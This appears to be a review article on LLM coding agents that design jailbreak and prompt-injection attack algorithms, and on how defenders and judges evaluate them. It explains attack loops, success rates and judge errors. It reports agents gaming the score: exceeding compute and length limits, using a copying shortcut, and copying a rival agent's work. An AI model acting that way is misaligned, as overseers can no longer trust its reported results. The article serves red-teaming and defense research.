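# Automated invention of attack methods by LLM agents, and how defenders respond

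## What an attack method is, and what it means for a model to invent one

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They are used in chatbots and in agents, systems that let a model browse the web, edit files or run commands. An *adversarial input* is an input designed to make a model misbehave. An *attack method* is a procedure, usually a computer program, that produces attacks on many targets. People wrote these programs by hand for most of the field's history, but since 2025 researchers have given much of this work to *coding agents*, language models that write, run and revise code over many steps without a person guiding each one.

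Most of the published work is called red teaming. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as structured testing, often with an adversary's methods, to find flaws in an AI system. Testers want to find the flaws before attackers do, but a program that finds them would work for attackers too.

### One attack, or a tool for making them

An attack method is like a tool that opens every lock of a certain type. Designing the tool is harder than patiently guessing the combination of one safe, but the tool also works on other safes with that lock, and it still works if the owner changes the combination. Someone who had guessed the combination would have to start again.

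*Claudini* (2026), a study in which agents design attack algorithms, draws the same line for language models. In the older automated systems a language model is itself the attacker and writes the malicious text. In the newer ones the model writes an algorithm, and the algorithm produces the text. The paper's notation makes this exact. A method M takes a target model and an output t that the attacker wants, and returns an input x:

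M(model, t) → x

A number called the loss measures how far the model is from producing t, so the attacker wants it low. An ordinary attack search keeps M fixed and looks for the x with the lowest loss. Inventing a method means searching for the M whose inputs reach the lowest loss on average over many different t. Scoring each candidate M takes a lot of computation, because it requires running a whole batch of ordinary searches with that M. The final score should also come from a *held-out test*, on targets that weren't used in development, because a method could otherwise do well just by fitting the practice targets.

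Breaking a defense can look like inventing an attack method. In AutoAdvExBench, an earlier benchmark that *Claudini* discusses, agents tried to break 75 defenses against adversarial inputs, and the best agents broke 21% of the real-world ones. Those agents worked on their own, much like the later systems, but they produced altered images fitted to one defense rather than a reusable attack method.

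Here, an agent has invented a method when it has written a procedure that nobody gave it and the *evaluator*, the fixed program or judge that scores each candidate, has ranked that procedure above the starting point. This is a fairly modest sense of "invent", because a clever recombination of known techniques also counts, even if it contains no new idea.

The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. Papers differ in how they count attempts and judge success, so two that report the same rate may have measured different things. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) counts a success only when at least two of three judge models agree that the reply was harmful. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allows one attempt per held-out task and uses each benchmark's own judge to decide whether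 it succeeded.

### What a search can change

Gautam and colleagues sort attack systems by what each system varies from one attempt to the next. With one addition, their scheme has four levels.

Many systems search over **single inputs**. The best known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It needs *white-box* access, meaning access to the target's internal weights, and uses it to improve a short string of text piece by piece until the target gives the wanted output. PAIR needs only *black-box* access, meaning access to the target's inputs and outputs. An attacker model writes a prompt in ordinary language, then revises it based on the target's reply. Gautam and colleagues put GCG and PAIR on separate rungs, but both methods produce a single piece of text.

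A search can also work on **written descriptions of strategies**. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack ideas in plain language and draws on it in later attempts. Humans wrote the procedure that turns these ideas into attacks, and the search does not change it.

When attack methods are **executable programs**, an agent can revise their structure as well as their wording. In Gautam and colleagues' AutoRISE, a coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks, so it can add a stage or reorder the steps.

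An attack method can also be **the weights of a trained attacker model**. For example, *GPT-Red* (2026) is an attacker model that learns by *self-play*, training at the same time as the models it attacks. Its skill is stored in billions of numbers rather than in text or code.

These levels are not a ranking, and other researchers divide the field differently. *AutoPI* (2026) separates systems that first train an attacker from those that run a language model or a search in a loop. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys evolutionary search, a family of techniques that generate better candidates from good ones, and notes that the candidates can be prompts, retrieved passages, programs or whole sequences of actions. Mao and colleagues sort systems by what each one keeps when it has finished, grouping trained attackers with prompts and placing algorithms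 and programs higher.

The most useful question about a system is probably what it keeps. A stored prompt may stop working when the target is next updated. A written strategy lasts longer, but a model has to interpret it each time. A program runs on the next target without changes, and a person can read it to see what it does. If the system keeps a trained model instead, nobody can read the strategy from its weights.

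Mao and colleagues consider even programs an inadequate way to store attacks, because when a stored attack fails on a new target, the tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack just doesn't fit. So their system stores explanations, which they call vulnerability concepts. Each one gives the reason an attack works, the condition it depends on, and the evidence that would prove the explanation wrong. For example, one concept is that a series of individually harmless steps can together remove a safeguard, whereas the specific steps would fit only one case.

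They also compared kinds of stored knowledge by freezing what several systems had retained and allowing one attack per held-out task against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Attacks based on their explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, against 32.8% for the best rival. Among the rivals, AutoRISE's program beat AutoDAN-Turbo's library of strategies in five of six pairings of benchmark and agent and tied in the sixth, but never led by more than about four points. In one pairing, a plain archive of successful attacks beat both by more than ten points. The frozen test also removes the feedback that a program-writing agent normally uses. The results therefore offer only weak support for the idea that a higher level of search produces stronger attacks.

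### Two kinds of target

The two standard attacks on language models are the jailbreak and the prompt injection. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys. The recruiter, who did nothing wrong, may never find out. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions directly into the system.

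Ordinary software has *vulnerabilities*, flaws that weaken its security, and an *exploit* is a working procedure that takes advantage of one. A vulnerability is called a *zero-day* while no public fix exists, and an *n-day* once the fix is public but not installed everywhere. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate jobs. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes exploit development as starting after the vulnerability is known. An exploit is already somewhat reusable, since it can work on many machines that run the same unfixed version.

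These targets differ mainly in what a defender can do afterwards. David C explains this through SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form reaches the database and runs there as a command. Databases treat commands and data as different things, so programmers could fix the underlying problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, a technique called a parameterised query. The database then cannot run the user's text as a command, whatever it contains.

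A language model has no such division. Instructions and data arrive as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give more weight to instructions from the right source, mark the untrusted parts, or add a filter. These measures all make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. NIST similarly judged in March 2025 that models of that time remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection despite a growing number of proposed defenses. It added that tests may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do.

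This is also why attack methods matter more than single attacks. A defender can block a known attack text, but David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase it, and a method is roughly a procedure for producing those rephrasings.

Flaws in code can be removed, but doing so may take years. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and by David C's account attacks peaked only around 2010, after which a decade of breaches pushed developers into better habits. The software around a model is also ordinary code, so its builders can fix it as they would any other program. If a model that reads strangers' emails has no access to sensitive tools, an injected instruction can do much less harm. David C recommends this kind of hard limit over trying to keep out every malicious text.

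Mao and colleagues used their explanations to repair the conditions that attacks had relied on, and the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points. In their main tests on that benchmark, about three in four attacks had succeeded, so a drop of that size would still leave many that work.

### History: before 2025

Research on adversarial inputs developed around image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. A change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. Experts designed the algorithms that found such changes. To test a new defense, someone often had to design an *adaptive attack*, one made with knowledge of that defense.

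Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, complained that designing attacks by hand took a lot of trial and error for every new case, and they tried to automate it without a language model. They worked on the hardest setting, where the attacker sees only the classifier's final answer. Existing attacks in this setting shared a structure and differed mainly in one function, which picks the next picture to try. So they kept the structure and searched for a better function. They defined a tiny programming language with ten arithmetic operations, generated random programs in it, discarded those that could not work, and scored the rest on a small, fast classifier. The best programs also worked on much larger classifiers, where they did as well as the leading hand-designed attacks, or better.

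Three years later, *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the skeleton and replaced the random generator with a language model. The model wrote a first batch of functions, merged pairs of good ones and made small changes to others, while a script scored each by how little it had to alter a picture. The researchers estimated that this cut design time from a month or two to a day or two, and believed they were the first to use a language model to develop attack algorithms. By 2024, then, a language model had designed part of an attack algorithm, but people still fixed everything except the one function it wrote, and the test pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images.

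In those years, humans invented the methods for attacking language models. GCG set the pattern for white-box attacks in 2023, and *Claudini* counts more than 30 methods descended from it. Language models also took part as attackers inside a fixed procedure, and PAIR and a related system called TAP are the usual examples. In the general arrangement NIST describes, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. No person has to write the individual prompts, but the procedure stays exactly as the researchers wrote it.

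### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

The means of changing the loop came from outside security. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a language model to write single functions that led to new mathematical results. In May 2025 it announced a much more general system, which *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents as a coding agent for designing algorithms. In each cycle, one component assembles a prompt, and two Gemini models, one fast and one stronger, propose new programs. Automatic evaluators run and score the programs, then store them in a database from which some are selected for the next prompts.

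Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system was a regular tool for chip design and had taken two days to find storage-management rules that used to take people months. Its one firm requirement is that a solution must be an algorithm that a machine can check.

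In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, published "autoresearch", a version of the idea that almost anyone could run. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy left a coding agent alone for two days with the 630-line training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and the same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. The setup has three parts: a file the agent may edit, a single number it must improve, and a time limit for each experiment.

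Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic tuning of machine-learning systems, which big laboratories had used for years. They were partly right, since the outer loop is much the same. But Kahn points out that AutoML tools tend to pick their next change by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, an older AutoML technique for designing models, was far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The evidence favors Karpathy, at least for attack algorithms, because the agents in *Claudini* did much better than a standard tuning program.

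Karpathy also said that a swarm of agents could do this for any measure that is reasonably quick to evaluate. Attack success is such a measure, because it can be evaluated by running the attack, having a judge check the replies and counting the successes. *Claudini* and AutoRISE both cite autoresearch as their template. Like Karpathy's, their agents had code to edit, a score to improve and a fixed budget for each try.

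## How an agent searches for an attack method

An autoresearch loop for attack methods has five parts, which feed each other:

library → agent → evaluator → keep or discard → memory → agent again

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting library | Known attacks, mostly written by people | A first program and ideas to build on |
| Agent | The current program, past results, rules on what it may change | An edited program |
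| Evaluator | The edited program, the target models, a fixed budget | A score, often with a breakdown |
| Keep-or-discard rule | The new score and the score to beat | The program for the next round |
| Memory | Each edit, its result, the agent's notes | A record to read before the next edit |

In April 2026, Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft published AutoRISE, a fairly plain version of this loop. The agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It may edit only one file, the program that writes the attacks, and not the code that runs the tests and computes the score. In each cycle, it reads the latest results, guesses why the score moved, edits the file to test that guess and starts a five-minute run. The system keeps the edit if the score goes up and otherwise restores the earlier version. Either way, the agent records its guess and the outcome in a scratchpad that it keeps across cycles.

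### Where each part can fail

AutoRISE starts from nine known techniques. A search that starts from fewer can do much worse. *Claudini* ran two agents with 33 published methods and then with only GCG. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with GCG alone (lower is better). GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03, respectively. The agents given only GCG could still search the internet, and Opus found another published method there, but its loss was still much higher than with the full library.

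Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *AgenticRed*. Their agent writes several complete attack systems in each generation, tries them on a small set of requests, and passes only the best one to the full test and the archive. When they removed the stronger of two designs from the starting archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation.

The agent itself can also limit the search. AgenticRed used GPT-5 and performed worse when DeepSeek-R1 replaced it. But GPT-5 often repeated ideas. In one series of ten generations, two design ideas appeared in every generation and a third appeared in eight. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the agent learned these ideas from published research and keeps returning to them.

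The evaluator has to give every program the same resources, or a program could score higher just by running longer. *Claudini* fixes the amount of computation, and AutoRISE fixes the running time. The evaluator also has to combine many results into one score. In AutoRISE, 60% of the score is attack success. The other 40% rewards variety, meaning attacks that differ from each other and from recent ones, and successes across more kinds of harm and more target models. Without the reward for variety, an agent could find one trick that works and keep repeating it. The drawback is that greater variety can raise the score even when the success rate doesn't improve.

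A candidate's overall score can also stay high while it gets much worse on one part of the task. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from modeling how much land burns in wildfires. The agent's two best candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference well within the noise. But the first had lost 0.086 on its score for northern forests, where fires do occur, while the second had lost only 0.004. A separate process that checked each region rejected the first candidate. This is one clear case from another field, but an attack program could easily raise its average in the same way while it stops working on a whole category of targets. AutoRISE's variety terms guard against only some of that.

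*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluator independent of the model that proposes changes. AutoRISE does this by locking the scoring code. Locking the code doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which an agent raises the score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Some agents in the *Claudini* runs did this.

An agent keeps a memory so that it doesn't repeat its failures. AgenticRed's systems check each new attack against a list of failed ones before trying it. After success rates had reached their maximum, later generations needed fewer tries per success, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the memory. But if a lucky score leads the agent to record a wrong explanation, that explanation also stays in its notes and can influence later edits.

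### Lucky scores

The keep-or-discard rule is harder to get right than it looks, because every score contains some luck. Suppose an edit really lowers the success rate by 5 points, and random variation in the measured change has a standard deviation of 5 points. About one time in six, the edit will look like an improvement. In those cases, the logged gain will average about 2.6 points, even though the edit made the program 5 points worse.

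Hu and Tang measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). They had language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school math problems, and held out 600 test items as a check. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the loop used 16 items to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

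The reported progress can even be entirely false. In one experiment that started from an already good instruction, the reported gains for loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but none beat the simple rule over a whole run. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

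None of these were attack tasks, and the models were rewriting instructions, not code. But AutoRISE uses the same kind of rule, often with few successes to compare. Its run against the better-defended models recorded 258 successes in 150 cycles, fewer than two per cycle, so one lucky reply could decide whether an edit was kept. Replies to the same attack also vary. When Gautam and colleagues sent their collected attacks to GPT-5.4 again, only about 29% of them worked on a given repeat. Read literally, the published rule also compares each score with the previous cycle's, even if the system discarded that cycle's edit, so an edit that follows a bad one would have a lower score to beat.

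### Why attack research suits the loop

A search like this needs far more scores than people could assign by hand. Attack research can supply them because a program can usually check whether an attack worked. In *Claudini*, the score is the loss, which a program can calculate. For an attack on ordinary software, the program can check whether the attacker gained the intended access. Jailbreaks are harder to score, but a judge model can score them quickly and passably well.

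AutoRISE's two main runs took 15.4 hours, cost about $116 in API charges, and required no human labeling. The first ran 36 cycles against four ordinary models, and the second ran 150 cycles against two better-defended ones. Each success cost about 7 cents in the first run and 29 cents in the second. Judging was the largest expense, at 54% to 72% of the total, because three models read every reply.

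Judging a defense is a different problem from judging an attack, as Zhang (2026) explains in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. The claim that an attack works is existential, so one input that breaks the model proves it. The claim that a defense works is implicitly universal because it covers every input of a given kind, so no number of failed attacks can prove it.

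Even a very good test result can mean less than it seems to. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The 1% applies only to the attack that was tested, and an attacker can use a different one. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) therefore recommends testing defenses against many existing attacks as well as adaptive ones.

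*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The original rates may well have been accurate for the attacks used to measure them, which were mostly fixed lists or generic programs with small budgets. The paper describes attacking in general as a repeated four-step loop that an algorithm, a language model or a person can run. This loop gives the attacker a clear stopping point, which the defender lacks.

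Test results can be unreliable even when the attack stays the same. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested one defense several times with the same attack, prompts and judge. The defense showed a statistically significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text it could read during the test.

Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, goes further, arguing that this difference in checking explains why AI's first big successes in security were on offense. Montenegro is an analyst at an advisory firm, and the article is opinion rather than research. The argument is convincing for whole defenses but weaker for single repairs because, as Montenegro accepts, a defender can automatically check that a patch is in place and that a particular exploit no longer works.

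The ease of proving that an attack works also creates a problem for attack research. Zhang complains that because one success on one version of one model is enough to publish, attack papers often test under favorable conditions and make threats look worse than they are.

### How much freedom the agent needs

Gautam and colleagues tested whether letting an agent rewrite the whole program was worth it. They ran AutoRISE for 30 cycles at each of three levels of freedom, starting from the same nine techniques each time. At the lowest level, the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. At the middle level, it could also add new templates in ordinary language. At the highest level, it could change anything in the program.

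| What the agent could change | Mean success rate, cycles 18–30 | Best single cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and added templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

The numbers-only search soon ran out of useful changes. The middle search, which could add templates, got further, but each new template raised the variety part of the score for only a cycle or two. The unrestricted agent kept improving for longer than either.

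The averages are better evidence than the peaks because they cover 13 cycles, so one lucky cycle can't change them much. Judging by the averages, full freedom seems to have mainly made good results more consistent, since the best cycles of the top two levels were only two points apart.

These results come from one target model, GPT-4.1, and apparently from one run per level, so an unknown part of the 15-point gap between the top two levels may come from an early lucky find rather than the extra freedom. The success rates were also measured on the model the agent practiced on, not on a held-out one. Gautam and colleagues say the gap might grow or shrink against a better-defended model. AutoRISE's lead over written strategies was much smaller in Mao and colleagues' frozen test, which allowed no feedback. If both results hold up, the advantage of writing code may come mostly from being able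 to keep revising it.

In a separate held-out test, Gautam and colleagues sent 200 attacks to five models that the agent had never practiced on. They chose these from the attacks that had succeeded in the run against four ordinary models, taking mainly those that drew the most harmful replies. The attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the strongest of eight existing collections of test prompts. This experiment tested a fixed list of the program's output, so the program itself might do better or worse when run against a new model.

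Success rates varied widely around the average, from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini and 65% on Phi-4-mini to 23% on Kimi-K2.5, 21% on Grok 4 and 3% on GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1-mini is a close relative of GPT-4.1, which was one of the four practice targets. Excluding GPT-4.1-mini reduces the lead over the same rival from 17 points to 8.5. One of the existing collections did better on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4.

The attacks from the longer run, against the two better-defended models, had a slightly lower average success rate of 35.7%, but their results were much more even across models. They worked more than 40% of the time on every held-out model except GPT-5.2, where they worked 8.5% of the time. Searching against harder targets may therefore produce attacks that transfer more widely, though two runs are limited evidence.

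### How far to trust the judges

All of AutoRISE's percentages depend on its three judge models. Gautam and colleagues tested the judges on 1,100 examples that people had already labeled. Initially, only 66.5% of the replies that the judges called successful jailbreaks really were (this percentage is called precision). Under the scoring rubric, taken from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT, the judges tended to count a reply as harmful if it merely engaged with the topic. An agent could therefore have raised its score by getting more harmless replies on the topic.

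Under the replacement rubric, the judges assess whether the reply would actually help someone do harm. Their precision rose to 91.3%, but the share of real successes they caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. This is probably a good trade for a search loop, because missing a success wastes a trial, while counting a failure as a success can send the search in the wrong direction.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on the target. If *p* is the true success rate, *r* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts, then

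measured rate = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Yuan and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of five people on 200 replies. The judge caught 93% of the real successes but wrongly counted 25% of the harmless replies (about 13 of 52) as successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 90% would be measured as 86%, but a true rate of 10% would be measured as 32%. In practice the error would be smaller, since many harmless replies are plain refusals that any judge can recognize. But false alarms distort results most on well-defended models, where nearly all replies are harmless. The difference between AutoRISE's 3% on GPT-5.2 and the 1.4% for the best existing collection is therefore too small to mean much.

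*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for harmless replies that had been judged harmful. That attack makes a huge number of attempts, which gives the judge many chances to make this error.

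Yuan and colleagues measured a precision of 91% for one of the same four judges, but on a very different sample, in which about three quarters of the attacks had really worked. The coin-flip result comes from human-labeled replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy refusals were gone and the rest were unusually hard to classify. It is therefore too pessimistic as a general estimate of judge accuracy, but more relevant to a search loop, which rewards the replies that a judge flags.

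Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. The automated judging in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89% of 600 examples and raised few false alarms, but it missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The leaderboard's success rates would therefore be too low, by different amounts for different subjects. In *MultiBreak* (2026), switching between two recent judges changed the success rate by about 30% on each of two models.

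AutoRISE used the same judges for its own attacks and for the existing collections, so some of the judges' errors should cancel out in the 17-point gain. They cancel fully only if the judges make the same mistakes on every kind of attack, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they don't. The 1,100 labeled examples came from existing datasets, so they can't show how the judges handle the agent's new attacks. A model also sometimes helped to grade its own reply, because two of the three judges were practice targets in the first run and the third was one of the held-out models.

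Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a flaw in the scoring. Nobody could do that for every trial in a loop of this kind, but labeling a sample of the 200 final attacks and the replies to them would have taken little work.

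## What the invented methods achieved against language models

Some attacks don't need a judge, because a program can check the result exactly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an early test of agents as attackers, used attacks of this kind. It gave agents 75 defenses for image classifiers to break. For each defense, the agent received the code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures slightly so that the classifier mislabeled them. The defense counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level.

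To find real research code, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers. They found 211 suitable ones with published code, but could get the code from only 46 of them to run. Those papers supplied 51 of the 75 defenses. The other 24 came from a Google course that presents known defenses in an easy-to-study form. A few months later, in the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of several agents.

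| Attacker | Real research code (51 defenses) | Course exercises (24 defenses) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Scores on the exercises predicted performance on real code poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on the exercises but better on the research code.

Many of the failures also had little to do with designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a form it could work with, and broke 11. In the first version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early release of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this release doesn't have. Showing an agent a published attack on the defense it faced made no significant difference. All these models date from mid-2025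 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Messy code was mostly not an obstacle in *Claudini*, because Panfilov and colleagues gave their agents working code for the 33 published methods. They also gave every trial the same computing budget. The figures below come from the paper's revision of November 10, 2026, and differ from those in the first version, from March 2026.

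### An agent against a tuning program

The agents practiced by designing an algorithm that makes a model output a random string of text fragments. A random string isn't harmful, so the model has no special reason to refuse, and the loss alone determines the score. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the parts of the published methods that only help with jailbreaks, so that all 33 could be compared as general search algorithms. They acknowledge that a method could rank badly on this task and still work well for its intended purpose.

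An agent could win such a contest just by finding better settings for an existing attack algorithm. If nobody had tuned those settings for the task, the agent would seem to have invented a better method. To check for this, the researchers tuned 25 published methods with Optuna, a standard program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings but can't change the algorithm itself. Optuna ran 100 trials for each method, or about 2,500 in all, while Claude's main run produced 124 versions.

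This table gives the loss for each agent's best method on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Lower is better.

| Who designed or tuned the method | Practice targets | Held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Optuna, tuning a published method | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Nobody (the same published method, untuned) | 3.78 | 4.02 |

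Opus and the Chinese model Kimi far outperformed the tuning program. GPT-5.5 also outperformed it, but its lead shrank by almost half on the held-out targets, where another Optuna-tuned method scored 2.24. GLM-5.1, also Chinese, beat the untuned methods but not the best tuned one.

The ranking compares models together with the tools they ran in, since Opus worked in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode. It also seems to rest on one run per agent. A second run could easily change the order of Opus and Kimi, though probably not their large lead over the rest. Price did not predict the result, as Kimi ran on a $20 subscription and Opus on a $200 one, although each run also needed five data-center GPUs.

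Claude's methods were not always the best. Panfilov and colleagues tested several of them on new random targets and five small models, two of which the agents had not used in their runs.

| Model | Best Claude-designed method | Best published method, tuned or untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.97 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B (new to the agent) | 0.67 | 0.27 |
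| Llama-3-8B (new to the agent) | 0.40 | 2.01 |

Claude's two best methods tied for the lowest average loss, at 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method. But against the best published method for each model, Claude's methods were clearly ahead on only two of the five models. On Gemma-2-2B, they performed worse than a 2024 method with its original settings.

Optuna's tuning was just as uneven. For one published method, tuning cut the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Both kinds of search probably fit a method partly to the model used during the search. The agents found a general algorithm that was better on average, but an older algorithm might still work better against a particular model.

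### From random strings to prompt injection

A harder test used a task the agents had never practiced. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model built on Meta's Llama 3 that has had *adversarial training*, meaning its developers trained it on attacks so that it would learn to resist them. It has a trusted role for the user's instruction and an untrusted role for outside text, and it is trained not to obey instructions in the outside text.

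Panfilov and colleagues ran 50 test cases. In each one, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the untrusted text contained an injection. The attack succeeded if the model output one particular word instead of doing what the user asked.

The best methods from Opus and Kimi each succeeded in all 50 cases. GPT-5.5's best method succeeded in 92% of cases, and the strongest of the tuned published methods in 82%. On a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the target model, Kimi's best method succeeded in 92% of cases and Opus's in 84%.

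Fifty cases are enough to show that the best agent-designed methods were better than the tuned one. They succeeded in nine cases where the tuned method failed, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 256 tries. GPT-5.5's lead over the tuned method is only five cases, which could easily be luck. A perfect score on 50 cases also doesn't guarantee success every time, since it is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

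The way the researchers chose versions may make the agents' results look slightly better. Claude's run produced more than a hundred versions, and at least one seems to have been included in the published comparison because it did well on SecAlign. However, the researchers also picked the strongest of the tuned baselines.

This transfer is the best evidence in *Claudini* that agents can design attack algorithms of general use. Their practice involved no prompt injection, no hardened model and no boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Panfilov and colleagues describe SecAlign's model family as unrelated to the three practice models. That slightly overstates the difference, because one of the three was Llama 2, an earlier model from the same company. The attacker's goal was also only to make the model output one word, which is probably easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task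 over many steps.

In a separate experiment, the best agent-designed method got past OpenAI's open safety classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, in up to 80% of tests on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Existing methods got past it in less than 50%.

All of these methods need white-box access, so an attacker could run them on a model whose weights are public, but not directly on a closed model available only through a company's service. The final tests also used compressed copies of the larger models, which may not resist attacks exactly as the full versions do. Panfilov and colleagues want attacks like these to become the minimum test for any new defense, but they don't consider their results a sudden, large increase in the strength of jailbreaks.

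### How the agents gamed the score

In one series of 189 versions, Claude stopped finding real improvements at around version 95. The lowest loss it reached within the rules was 1.19. It then started to work around the rules by using longer inputs than the test allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and beginning each run from the best answer of the previous one, which gave it more computation than the budget permitted. The loss fell to 0.03, but these versions were not effective on the held-out targets.

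GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input was longer than the random string that the model had to produce, so an algorithm could start by copying the string into the input. This lowered the loss without improving the search. The method reached a loss of 0.09 on the practice targets and 0.04 on the held-out ones, where no legitimate method in the comparison did as well.

Testing on held-out targets could not reveal this shortcut, because copying works just as well on a new random string. The prompt injection test revealed it: the shortcut method did worse than the tuned baseline, while GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut did better. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the shortcut and excluded the shortcut method from the main comparison.

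Claude had fitted its methods to particular practice cases, and testing on held-out cases was enough to reveal this. A loophole in the task itself is also present in the held-out cases, so researchers need a different task to find it. Many studies of attack agents test only on held-out cases, so they could miss a shortcut like GPT-5.5's.

In the run that started from GCG alone, the Codex agent noticed that a Claude Code run was competing for the same GPUs, looked at Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from a point before this happened. If they had missed it, a held-out test would not have revealed the copying, because a copied method can still work well, and Codex would have received credit for Claude's work.

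### RedDarwin: improving old jailbreaks

In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to develop jailbreaks in a black-box setting. They started with 47 published methods, each stored as a program. The agent revised and combined these methods and wrote some new ones, using the target models' replies as feedback. It produced 72 candidates, of which the system kept 65.

During development, the agent practiced on 50 harmful requests and four models. It improved 44 of the 47 original methods, and their mean success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3%. Developing one method took about seven hours on average, including pauses, and 156 calls to a language model. The gains usually came in stages, and 47 of the 65 methods that the system kept contained at least two separate improvements.

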